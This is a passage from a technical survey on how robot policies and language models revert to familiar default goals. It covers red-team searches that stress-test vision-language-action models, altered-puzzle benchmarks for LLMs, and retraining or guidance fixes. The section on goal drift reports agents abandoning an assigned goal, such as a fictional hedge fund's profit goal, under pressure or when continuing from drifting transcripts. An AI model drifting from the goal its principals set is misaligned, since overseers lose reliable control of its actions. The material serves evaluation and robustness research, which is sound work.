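2. Run a scripted solver, and discard the proposal if the task is impossible.
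3. Run the agent several times, and record how often it completes the given goal and the default goal.
4. Calculate the regret, and score the proposal by the smaller of the regret and the default-goal rate.
5. Change the best proposals slightly, for example by moving an object, naming another target or rewording the instruction. Keep several different kinds so that the search does not settle on one failure.
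6. Repeat until the budget runs out.
7. Rerun the best proposals with fresh starting states and random seeds, and report only those results as rates.

Suppose the default is to put the bowl on the plate, and the tester runs each of four proposals ten times. A task the solver completes has a best possible success rate of 100%.

| Instruction and layout | Solver succeeds | Given goal completed | Bowl put on plate | Failure | Regret | Score |
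|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate, usual layout | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup on plate, cup out of reach | No | 0% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoon on plate, spoon flat on table | Yes | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Cup on plate, cup beside bowl | Yes | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A search for failure alone would select the out-of-reach cup, and a search for regret would select the spoon, which the robot usually fumbles. The combined score selects the cup beside the bowl.

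The tester then tries changes to that layout. Rewording the instruction makes little difference, but with the cup behind the bowl, the robot puts the bowl on the plate in eight of ten runs. In 50 fresh runs of this layout, it does so 31 times. The tester should therefore report a rate of 62%, with a Wilson interval of 48% to 74%, rather than the 80% from the search. The tester still needs a control without the bowl, because the robot may be unable to reach the cup in its new position.

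### Automated searches on robots

Researchers have built several automated searches to test robot policies since 2024. Those described here score task success or a drop in performance, and none distinguishes pursuing a wrong goal from failing in general.

The first searches changed the wording of the instructions. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model a picture of the scene and a short description of the task, and asked it for instructions that would challenge the robot. They then showed it the instructions that had caused failures and asked for more. On the CALVIN benchmark, the success rate of a policy called 3D-Diffuser fell from 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, another benchmark, it fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can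 fell from 76.0% to 30.8% with the first batch of generated instructions, before the vision-language model had been shown any failures.

CALVIN's scenes allow many tasks, so in some of these failures the agent could have completed another familiar task instead. The study's simulator already checked whether the requested task was complete. Checking the other tasks too would have shown which failures were of this kind.

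Searches that look only for failure can also become repetitive. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction generator trained to cause failures tends to settle on a few trivial failures. They trained theirs to produce varied instructions, which lowered the average task success rate from 93.33% to 5.85% in tests on π0 and OpenVLA.

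In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the best instruction found in each of eight styles, such as slang or needless detail. They used LIBERO-Goal partly because policies could solve suites such as LIBERO-Spatial from the images alone.

Their search scored each instruction by p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate with that instruction. The score is highest at 50% and zero when the robot always fails. They chose this over maximizing failure to avoid unrealistic instructions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, which kept the instruction fixed and changed the scene. Their search, Q-DEG, varied 25 numbers that set some colors and the positions of objects, the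 camera and the light. It ran each scene four times and set the failure score to zero if all four runs failed.

The rule suited Q-DEG because the researchers wanted successful runs for further training. For a tester looking for defaults, both scores have the same flaw as regret estimated from the agent's best past return. A robot that moves the bowl whenever it is asked for the cup never succeeds, so its most obvious default would score zero. Even a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has an 81% chance of failing four runs in a row. A solver can screen out impossible scenes without discarding these cases.

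Q-DEG kept its scenes consistent with the instruction. If the task was to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a random change moved the two apart, the program moved them back together with the smallest possible adjustment. A search for defaults needs the same kind of repair, because otherwise the instruction may no longer describe anything on the table.

The real-robot trials in the same study may show wrong-target behavior. In one task, the original policy frequently moved its gripper toward the same empty area to the upper right of the correct bowl. Zhao and colleagues attribute such clustered failures to overfitting to spatial patterns in the training data, which would be consistent with the policy reaching for a remembered place. But they score these runs simply as failures.

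Other projects automate different parts of testing. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) predicts how much environmental changes will harm a policy's performance, using the policy's training data and written descriptions of the changes. *SceneSmith* (2026) generates whole indoor scenes and automatically judges whether a robot completed its task, agreeing with human labels in 99.7% of 300 cases. A judge that reliable would help find defaults if it also checked whether the robot completed a familiar goal.

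### Why a search result is not a failure rate

A search looks for episodes in which the agent fails, so the failure rate among those it collects depends on the search as well as the agent. In Q-DEG's results, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of episodes on the standard LIBERO-Spatial tasks, but in 77.4%, 55.0% and 38.0% on difficult scenes that three methods collected from the same 25-number space. The last three figures are not estimates of how often the policy would fail in ordinary use.

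Luck exaggerates the results further. Suppose a search tries 40 layouts, and in each one the robot has a 30% chance of pursuing its default goal. With ten runs per layout, there is an 86% chance that at least one layout will show a rate of 60% or more. Fresh runs in the chosen layout correct for this luck, but they measure the rate only in that layout.

*Importance weighting* can sometimes turn such results into an overall rate. Uesato and colleagues gave each test episode a weight equal to its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test. With p_X and q for these two probabilities, and c_t equal to 1 if episode t is a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n episodes is

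P̂ = (1/n) Σ_t [p_X(x_t) / q(x_t)] c_t.

For example, suppose the cup stands behind the bowl in 1% of ordinary episodes but in half of a 1,000-episode test. Each of those 500 test episodes has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the robot falls back on the bowl in 400 of them and in no other episodes, the estimated overall rate is 400 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.8%. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of about 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

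The weights are correct only if the tester knows both probabilities and the test can produce every kind of episode in which the agent fails. For held-out goals, the first probability is often unknown, because nobody has recorded how often people ask for the cup on the plate. In that case, the tester can report the conflicts the search found and, separately, the default-goal rate in a random sample from a clearly described set of goals and layouts.

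A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. One method that Uesato and colleagues compared reran the agent from every starting condition that had led to a failure in training. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, even though that agent still failed from other starting conditions. Karnik and colleagues likewise warn that their method may miss some ways a robot can fail.

The kinds of changes a search can make matter as much as the number of episodes. In the main maze experiments, ACCEL's edits could not move the cheese out of the corner, so with α = 0 the search could not produce a distinguishing level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, the search found such levels and prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0. Similarly, a search that changes only the lighting or the wording may not be able to expose a robot's default.

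If only one thing varies, the tester may be able to try every possibility. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in one maze by placing the cheese in each of 122 squares, and found squares where even some agents trained on high-regret levels did poorly. For larger spaces, the tester can check the search by running it on an agent with a known default, such as OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO-Object scenes. If the search misses that default, then finding none in a new agent is very weak evidence that the new agent has none.

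## Testing language models on altered familiar tasks

A language model receives its goal as a prompt, and its training text includes many famous puzzles and their solutions. A tester can change a detail of such a puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong, then check which version the model solves. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up a horse called Friday has solved the familiar puzzle instead of the one in the prompt.

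To reveal reversion, the change has to alter the correct answer, as in the robot tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways without changing the answers. Frontier models mostly performed well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. But a model could pass this test by recalling the original answers, so it can't show whether the model reverted.

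### Noticing the change and still getting it wrong

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, using 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 puzzles altered from ten well-known ones. For the mathematics problems, one language model proposed changes, and a second model and then a person discarded any altered problem that was contradictory, was unsolvable or had the same answer as the original. Only 34 of 450 altered problems from the AIME competition were kept.

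One puzzle starts with a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, so their number never grows. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and produced the famous Fibonacci sequence.

To separate such errors from misunderstandings, another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether they reflected the altered condition. With p_k = 1 if response k did and 0 if it didn't, the accuracy among responses that noticed the condition is

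Σ_k 1[â_k = a*_k] p_k / Σ_k p_k,

where â_k is the model's answer and a*_k the correct one. The table shows results for the puzzles, in percent, first without long reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Noticed the condition | Correct when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 → 96.3 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 → 97.4 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0 → 97.3 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 → 79.7 | 80.0 → 65.9 |
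| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 → 94.1 | 70.1 → 69.4 |

With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B noticed the condition more often but got far fewer of those puzzles right, so overlooking the condition can't explain most of its errors. Lack of ability is also a poor explanation, because the same model solved many more of the puzzles with long reasoning off. Long reasoning barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, so it doesn't always have this effect.

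A model can answer wrongly without giving the familiar answer, so Jang, Kim and colleagues used numerical representations of the text to compare each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Their *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy stayed roughly steady until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong responses, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on. The measure is rough, since a paragraph about breeding rabbits may resemble the original solution regardless of its conclusion. Checking whether the final answer matches the answer to the original problem would be more direct.

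### The same logic in a new setting

A competence control for an altered puzzle should keep the puzzle's logic but remove its resemblance to the famous version. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes such controls. One of its puzzles starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The solver must say whether all of them can end up the same color. They can't. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so all of them can end up maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. The control replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams, and again makes two of the groups equal in size.

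The table shows accuracy in percent on 64 puzzles for six of the nine models tested.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Altered puzzle | Same logic, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models did better in the new setting than on the altered puzzle, so resemblance to the famous version hurt their performance. But o1 gained only 9 points and still failed 41% of the time in the new setting. By this measure, resemblance explains less than a fifth of its failures on the altered puzzle.

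Reading the solutions suggests a larger share. Of the full set of 97 altered puzzles, o1 got 39 wrong, and human annotators judged 22 of those solutions nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution. A model may still recognize the famous puzzle in the new settings, which would make the controls too hard and the first estimate too low.

The annotators also found traces of the original problem in six of o1's correct solutions. For the altered chameleons, o1 reached the answer "yes" through the original puzzle's algebraic argument and never mentioned the simple pairing. Checking only the final answer would have missed this, just as checking only where a robot ends up would miss a detour.

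### Results on newer models

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the altered versions and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Solving the originals is weak evidence of understanding, because a model could do it from memory. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. o3's advantage seems to conflict with the Qwen results, but o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of long reasoning.

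*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, all without extended reasoning, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed, such as the one where the cowboy leaves on Monday. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The altered riddles are therefore easy to understand, although the study did not separately check that the models understood them. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick. This shows that they followed a familiar procedure, which need not produce the original riddle's answer.

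The researchers also tested memory by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. Recall is the nearest equivalent here to the number of demonstrations a robot is given. Models don't always revert to a riddle they remember, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, but they solved 34.6% and 86.0% of the altered ones, respectively.

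Similar errors occur outside riddles. *MedEinst* (2026) altered medical cases so that the usual diagnosis was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the usual diagnosis 60.9% of the time, and larger models were not reliably more robust. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should normally switch doors, so that switching was the wrong choice. Several models still recommended it.

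### Passing by expecting a trick

A model could also pass a test made up only of altered tasks by adopting a different default, such as always choosing the less obvious answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a question that spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but a model that always recommends driving would get this right without considering the car. Testers can catch this by also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is the right answer.

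If p_A is the probability of choosing the more demanding action when the hidden constraint applies, and p_R is the same probability after the tester removes the constraint, then *selectivity* is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always drives has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0. The table shows some results for 100 pairs of everyday scenarios.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
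| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest p_A of the ten models tested but ranks fourth on selectivity. Scenarios like the car wash one, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained hard. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of them when the constraint applied.

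Li and colleagues checked whether models had missed the constraint by stating it outright, for example by adding that a couch was too heavy to carry. They compared this with adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover. Stating the constraint raised p_A by 0.11 to 0.16 for the three models that gained most and by at most 0.07 for the others. Some of those three models' errors therefore came from failing to infer the constraint rather than from knowing it and reverting anyway.

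A separate experiment with seven open-weight models varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Every model's preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, with a roughly constant shift toward driving. Distance would have made no difference if the need to bring the car had determined the answer. The one model that chose driving at 100 meters was also less inclined to walk for coffee, so its correct answer is weak evidence that it had reasoned about the car.

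### A language model in a gridworld

Language models also act as agents, so testers can study their movements as they would a robot's. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid one square at a time toward a goal square, with the whole grid visible as text. They used five grid sizes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten runs per grid.

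The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell as grids became larger or more crowded. It did not change significantly when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. A habit of heading for one corner would probably have shown up in these comparisons. But the agent's goal was always to reach the marked square, so the comparisons don't test a new kind of goal.

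Adding keys came closer to testing whether the agent fell back on a familiar goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so picking up the key was mostly a detour. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. A better baseline than an assumed 50% would be how often it took the same route without the key there. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

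The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then calculated the best moves on each reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed grid, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than pursuit of another goal.

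That figure needs a chance baseline because a move can be correct on an inaccurate map by luck. The true grid also explained the agent's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one (about 87% to 83%). The researchers attribute this partly to forcing a blurry map to show a single position for the goal. Editing the activations changed the agent's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so the maps' causal role is still unclear.

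Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% by chance. The map and longer sequences of moves were easier to predict before reasoning than afterward. Reasoning seems to make these harder to recover while making the next move clearer.

### Measuring effort against ability

An agent may fail a task because it doesn't fully use its skills. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by testing a model on subtasks, inferring its abilities from the results, and comparing its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. The tasks require models to gather information, exert mental effort and carry out plans. Most models were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

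Suppose an agent finds each of three facts correctly 95% of the time when asked for that fact alone, and combines the three correctly 90% of the time when given them. If errors are independent, it should complete the whole task in 0.95³ × 0.9, or about 77%, of attempts. If it completes only 50%, its success rate is about 65% of the rate expected from its performance on the separate steps.

This controls for competence on long tasks, but a shortfall on the full task doesn't show that the agent fell back on a familiar goal. The agent might have stopped early, or keeping track of all the steps together might require a skill that the subtasks don't test.

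### Drift and ambiguous prompts

An agent can start on the right goal and gradually abandon it. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of language-model agents, calls this *goal drift* and measures it as deviation from a neutral baseline. It measures drift either when the environment contains competing goals or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the agents tested drifted more in long tasks that required adaptation and under adversarial pressure. The results suggest that the agents became more prone to copying patterns as their context grew.

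In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund and mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they continued from a record of weaker agents drifting from the goal, they often drifted too.

Drift comes from what has happened during the episode, while reversion comes from training. To tell them apart, a tester can restart the agent from the point where it went wrong, with the original goal but none of the earlier context. If the agent follows the goal, the context probably caused the failure, but if it repeats the familiar behavior, reversion is more likely. Timing alone can't distinguish the two because reversion can also be gradual, as it was when Qwen3's reasoning moved toward the old solution.

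Ambiguity is harder to rule out, since a model may have answered a reasonable reading of the prompt. For example, the word "some" can mean "some but not all" or "at least one". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that the language model OLMo-3 chose the first reading 75.6% of the time before further training and 39.7% after training on examples of reasoning. Two versions of a model can therefore respond differently to the same prompt even if neither has reverted to a familiar task. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) found that people and weaker models both struggle with questions that invite a reasonable inference.

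Testers can reduce this problem in several ways. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended but valid answer. Li and colleagues kept only scenarios that passed a set of checks, including that at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action, and 100 of 141 candidates passed. Because a model might mistake an odd condition for a typo, Jang, Kim and colleagues tried three hints that the problem was correct as written. When Qwen3-32B had noticed the condition, the hints raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%. It scored 75% on the original problems, so suspected typos probably explain only part of the gap, though the altered problems may also differ in difficulty.

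The model that scores the answers can have a default too. Li and colleagues removed the hidden constraint from some scenarios, but a GPT-5.4 judge that had been told about the constraint marked 95 of 96 correct answers in those scenarios as wrong. A judge that received only the question, the correct answer and the response made no errors in 480 cases.

### Limits of the comparison with robots

Language models may not revert to familiar tasks as often as OpenVLA-OFT, which tends to reach for the familiar object. A robot fine-tuned on LIBERO has at most a few dozen tasks to fall back on, while a language model learns from far more varied text, in which similar wording can lead to many different requests. The prompt is also usually the language model's only source of information about the task. The wording of a famous riddle can prompt a familiar response, as a familiar scene can for a robot,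 but most prompts don't resemble one famous task so closely.

The variety also makes it harder to establish that a goal is new, because people outside the developer usually can't search a language model's training text. The word-for-word completion test can show that a model has seen the original riddle, but not that it has never seen the altered one, which may have entered the training text after it was published. Success on an old altered puzzle is therefore weaker evidence than success on a newly written one.

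A vision-language-action model's failure is also weak evidence about the language model inside it, because fine-tuning on narrow robot data may have trained it to ignore distinctions it could previously make. The altered-puzzle scores do not measure how often language models revert to familiar answers in ordinary use, since testers choose puzzles where those answers are strong.

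## Judging whether a change in training or inference restored goal following

When tests show that a robot falls back on a default goal, its developer may retrain it or change how it computes its actions, and then run the tests again. A drop in pursuit of the default looks like success, but a robot with a broken gripper would show the same drop. Let N be the share of episodes in which the robot completes the named goal, D the share in which it completes the default, and O the share in which it does anything else, including nothing. If each episode ends at the first completion, the three shares add up to 1, so any changes in them satisfy

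ΔN = −ΔD − ΔO.

If D falls by 20 points and O rises by 20, the robot follows its instructions no better than before. The developer therefore has to show that N rose.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a repair that leaves the trained policy as it is. The policy predicts its next actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and the robot carries out

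a_guided = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy, and a larger ω amplifies the difference the instruction makes. If the arm would move 2 cm left without the instruction and 1 cm right with it, an ω of 1.5 moves it 2.5 cm right. The researchers used 1.5 for most models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. The table shows results on LIBERO-CF before and after this change, as percentages of episodes.

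| Model | Touched named object | Touched familiar object | Completed named task | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 63.0 → 59.3 | 9.6 → 9.6 | 45.0 → 27.6 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 → 40.5 | 65.6 → 59.8 | 13.2 → 16.8 | 60.9 → 43.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 5.8 | 83.6 → 81.9 | 0.4 → 0.9 | 78.6 → 76.3 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 → 39.7 | 56.1 → 55.6 | 13.8 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 42.6 |

π0 completed the familiar task much less often, but it completed the named task exactly as often as before. If no episode completed both, the share that completed neither rose from 45.4% to 62.8%. π0 also touched the familiar object nearly as often as before. It completed the familiar task about 71 times for every 100 episodes with such a touch before the change, and about 47 times after it. So guidance mainly made π0 worse at finishing what it started, with at most a small improvement in its choice of object.

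X-VLA completed the named task more often, but it also completed the familiar task more often. How often it touched each object barely changed, so much of its gain probably came from better handling of whatever it touched. π0.5 gives the best evidence of better goal following. The share of episodes in which it touched the named object rose by almost 10 percentage points, and it also completed the named task more often.

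In this version, the same policy makes both predictions, and its predictions can become unreliable when the instruction is removed. The researchers therefore also tried making the second prediction with a separate model trained without instructions. With that model, π0.5 touched the named object in 46.3% of episodes and completed the named task in 21.7%. They also tried a common method from image generation, in which one network learns to make both predictions because the text is randomly removed during training. On the Spatial suite, this reduced π0.5's success on named tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the policy completed the familiar task in 86.5% of episodes.

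On the physical robot, guidance with the separate model helped more in some scenes than in others. When told to take the mustard or the Pringles, π0.5 went to the right object in all 20 trials, up from 14, and picked it up in 10, up from 5. With the three identical cups, it went to the correct side in 7 of 20 trials, up from 5, and still went to the middle cup in 12. On four less familiar tasks with ten trials each, guidance raised successes from 3 to 8 with no demonstrations of those tasks, from 8 to 20 with one demonstration of each, and from 22 to 30 with two. With no demonstrations, three of the four tasks had no successes, with or without guidance.

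### Guiding two routes separately

In π0.5, the instruction affects the arm through two routes. The image route helps the arm find an object that has been moved, while the direct route pulls it toward the object's old place. Amplifying the whole instruction strengthens both effects, so Zhang and colleagues designed a method that treats the two routes separately.

π0.5 produces actions by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. Let v be the adjustment it predicts at one step. The method predicts v again with each route blocked and takes the differences:

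v_image = v − v(image route blocked),
v_direct = v − v(direct route blocked).

It then uses v + 5·v_image − v_direct, which strengthens the first effect and removes the second. The table compares this formula with ordinary guidance on π0.5. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the requested object (or first touched it, in tasks without a grasp), and the second is the success rate.

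| Test | No guidance | Whole instruction | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks, success only | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
| Target moved, Object suite | 22.0 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 52.6 / 40.8 |
| Target moved, three suites | 62.6 / 31.7 | 61.1 / 29.6 | 76.5 / 44.7 |
| New request, three suites | 44.6 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 50.4 / 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | 17.7 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 17.9 | 30.9 / 18.2 |

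Separate guidance more than doubled both numbers for moved targets in the Object suite and lowered performance on the original tasks by only 1.5 points. Whole-instruction guidance lowered performance on the original tasks by 9 points and sometimes strengthened the wrong behavior. When asked for alphabet soup in a new position, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without guidance. With whole-instruction guidance, it reached the soup in 5 and mostly grasped the butter that was now in the soup's old place. With separate guidance, π0.5 reached moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, having never reached it before.

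The gains are smaller for new requests than for moved targets, so the 52.6% figure is not a good estimate of how well the method restores pursuit of held-out goals. On LIBERO-CF, separate guidance brought the gripper to the named object more often than whole-instruction guidance did, but it hardly changed the success rate. Success can also rise because the robot handles objects better, even if it reaches the right object no more often. When targets in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached all of them with and without separate guidance, but its success rate was 85.0% with it and 47.5% without.

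Zhang and colleagues chose the multiplier of 5 using starting states that also appear in the evaluation, which could slightly inflate the results. The method also needs a useful signal to amplify. For BBQ sauce, the model attended little more to the correct bottle than to other objects, and guidance did not help.

### Labels for what the robot could have done

Changing the training data can teach a policy a distinction it never learned. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to write instructions for things a robot could have done in a recording but didn't. For example, given a recording of a wheeled robot driving straight past an orange table, the method takes three steps.

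1. The vision-language model proposes another instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a matching simple command, "turn right".
2. A small policy that has learned only such simple commands generates the movement from that camera view.
3. The new instruction and movement join the training data as an alternative ending to the recording.

The same view now goes with two instructions and two different movements, so a policy that ignores the instruction can no longer predict both. Glossop and colleagues motivate this with a lower limit on the conditional mutual information that Lian and colleagues bounded from above. For an observation o, instruction ℓ, action a and simple command c,

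I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

If four commands are equally common in a view and the instruction always determines which one applies, the limit is 2 bits.

In real-world navigation tests with 27 instructions, the added labels raised success by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it, even though human judges rated only about 70% of those labels as accurate. For a robot arm, added labels doubled success on six tasks with distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, policies trained with and without the added labels performed about equally well, so a test with only one plausible target would not have shown the benefit.

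When distractors were present, the ordinary policy was often split between several plausible actions. This is poor goal following, but not a return to a single default. A goal-confusion table for both policies would show how much of the gain came from pursuing wrong goals less often.

The same question remains open for the training method of Lian and colleagues, who kept the existing data and changed what training rewards. Besides imitation, their method rewards

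log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v),

which measures how much the action helps someone who has already seen the image v to guess the instruction ℓ. It raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated robot tasks, and from 71 to 97 of 120 trials at picking and placing real vegetables. Success rates alone do not show whether the robot now chose the right vegetable more often or dropped fewer of them. Lian and colleagues regard collecting ambiguous scenes, where the robot needs the instruction, as the more fundamental long-term solution.

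### One instruction in two different scenes

Glossop and colleagues keep the view the same and change the instruction, which discourages the agent from acting on the scene alone. Chen and colleagues address agents that rely on the instruction and ignore the scene, by changing the scene under the same instruction. For example, if the milk is on the left in one training scene and on the right in another, the agent cannot reach it in both by repeating one memorized movement.

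To make such pairs in simulation, they mirrored the layout of a recorded demonstration and the gripper's path, then replayed the mirrored path in the new scene. They kept only replays that completed the task, and trained on each demonstration and its counterpart in the same update.

The π0.5 policies compared had the same trainable parts, number of steps and batch size, and each result is an average over three training runs. Training with new scenes and paired updates raised success with exchanged objects from 36% to 59%, and on changed tasks from 21% to 28%. Most of the gain with exchanged objects came from the new scenes, which raised success to 56% even without paired updates.

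Three policies for a real robot arm each learned from 400 demonstrations. One policy's demonstrations all used a single layout, while the other two policies had 100 demonstrations in each of four layouts. With objects in unseen positions, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the four-layout policy in 30, and the four-layout policy with paired updates in 35. In the original layout, the single-layout policy succeeded in all 40 trials and each four-layout policy in 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

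Paired training improved only what the new data varied. When a LIBERO-Spatial instruction named a new destination, the official π0.5 put the bowl in its old destination in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 3 for the policy with paired training. When the instruction named a new object, both policies still picked up the bowl. The training scenes had shown destinations in different places, but every Spatial instruction named the same black bowl, so the policy could learn the tasks without using that word.

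A changed scene must also look different in a way that shows which action is required. In an early experiment on the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back. This changed the required movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the robot had two different movements to imitate for the same instruction and no clear visual cue for choosing between them. Success stayed at 93% with left-to-right mirroring, and rose to 97% when a shift was added to the front-to-back mirroring.

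### More demonstrations of the same kind

Emukpere and colleagues tested whether more data alone would help when objects could stand anywhere on the table. They increased the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 and ran 100 test episodes at each size.

| Model | Success | Reached named object | Grasped any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 2% → 1% | 4% → 4% | 12% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 4% → 6% | 11% → 16% | 13% → 15% |

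SmolVLA did not improve, and π0.5's small gains could be chance. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on LIBERO. Using all of the original demonstrations instead of 25% changed success with exchanged objects by less than 5 points on three suites and lowered it from 39.6% to 23.8% on the fourth, Object. On the real arm, quadrupling the demonstrations in a single layout raised success in unseen positions from 1 to 3 of 50 trials, ten of which used an unseen object. Spreading the larger number of demonstrations over four layouts and using paired updates raised success to 43 of 50.

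More practice on the old goals did little to restore goal following. Chen and colleagues gave the ordinary policy further reinforcement learning on its training tasks. Its success rate during this training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its scores with exchanged objects and changed tasks all stayed within 4 points of their earlier values.

Varied scenes were not enough to produce goal following in Emukpere and colleagues' experiments, where the robots failed even though every random layout required a different reach. Weak skill is part of the reason, as SmolVLA rarely grasped anything and did poorly even with one object on the table. Too little training may be another, so the results don't rule out that extra demonstrations could help. Each demonstration lasts 2.5 seconds at 20 steps per second, so the larger dataset has about 5 million steps. Their default training run uses 30,000 batches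 of 128 examples, or 3.84 million. If they kept that setting, training did not cover the larger dataset even once.

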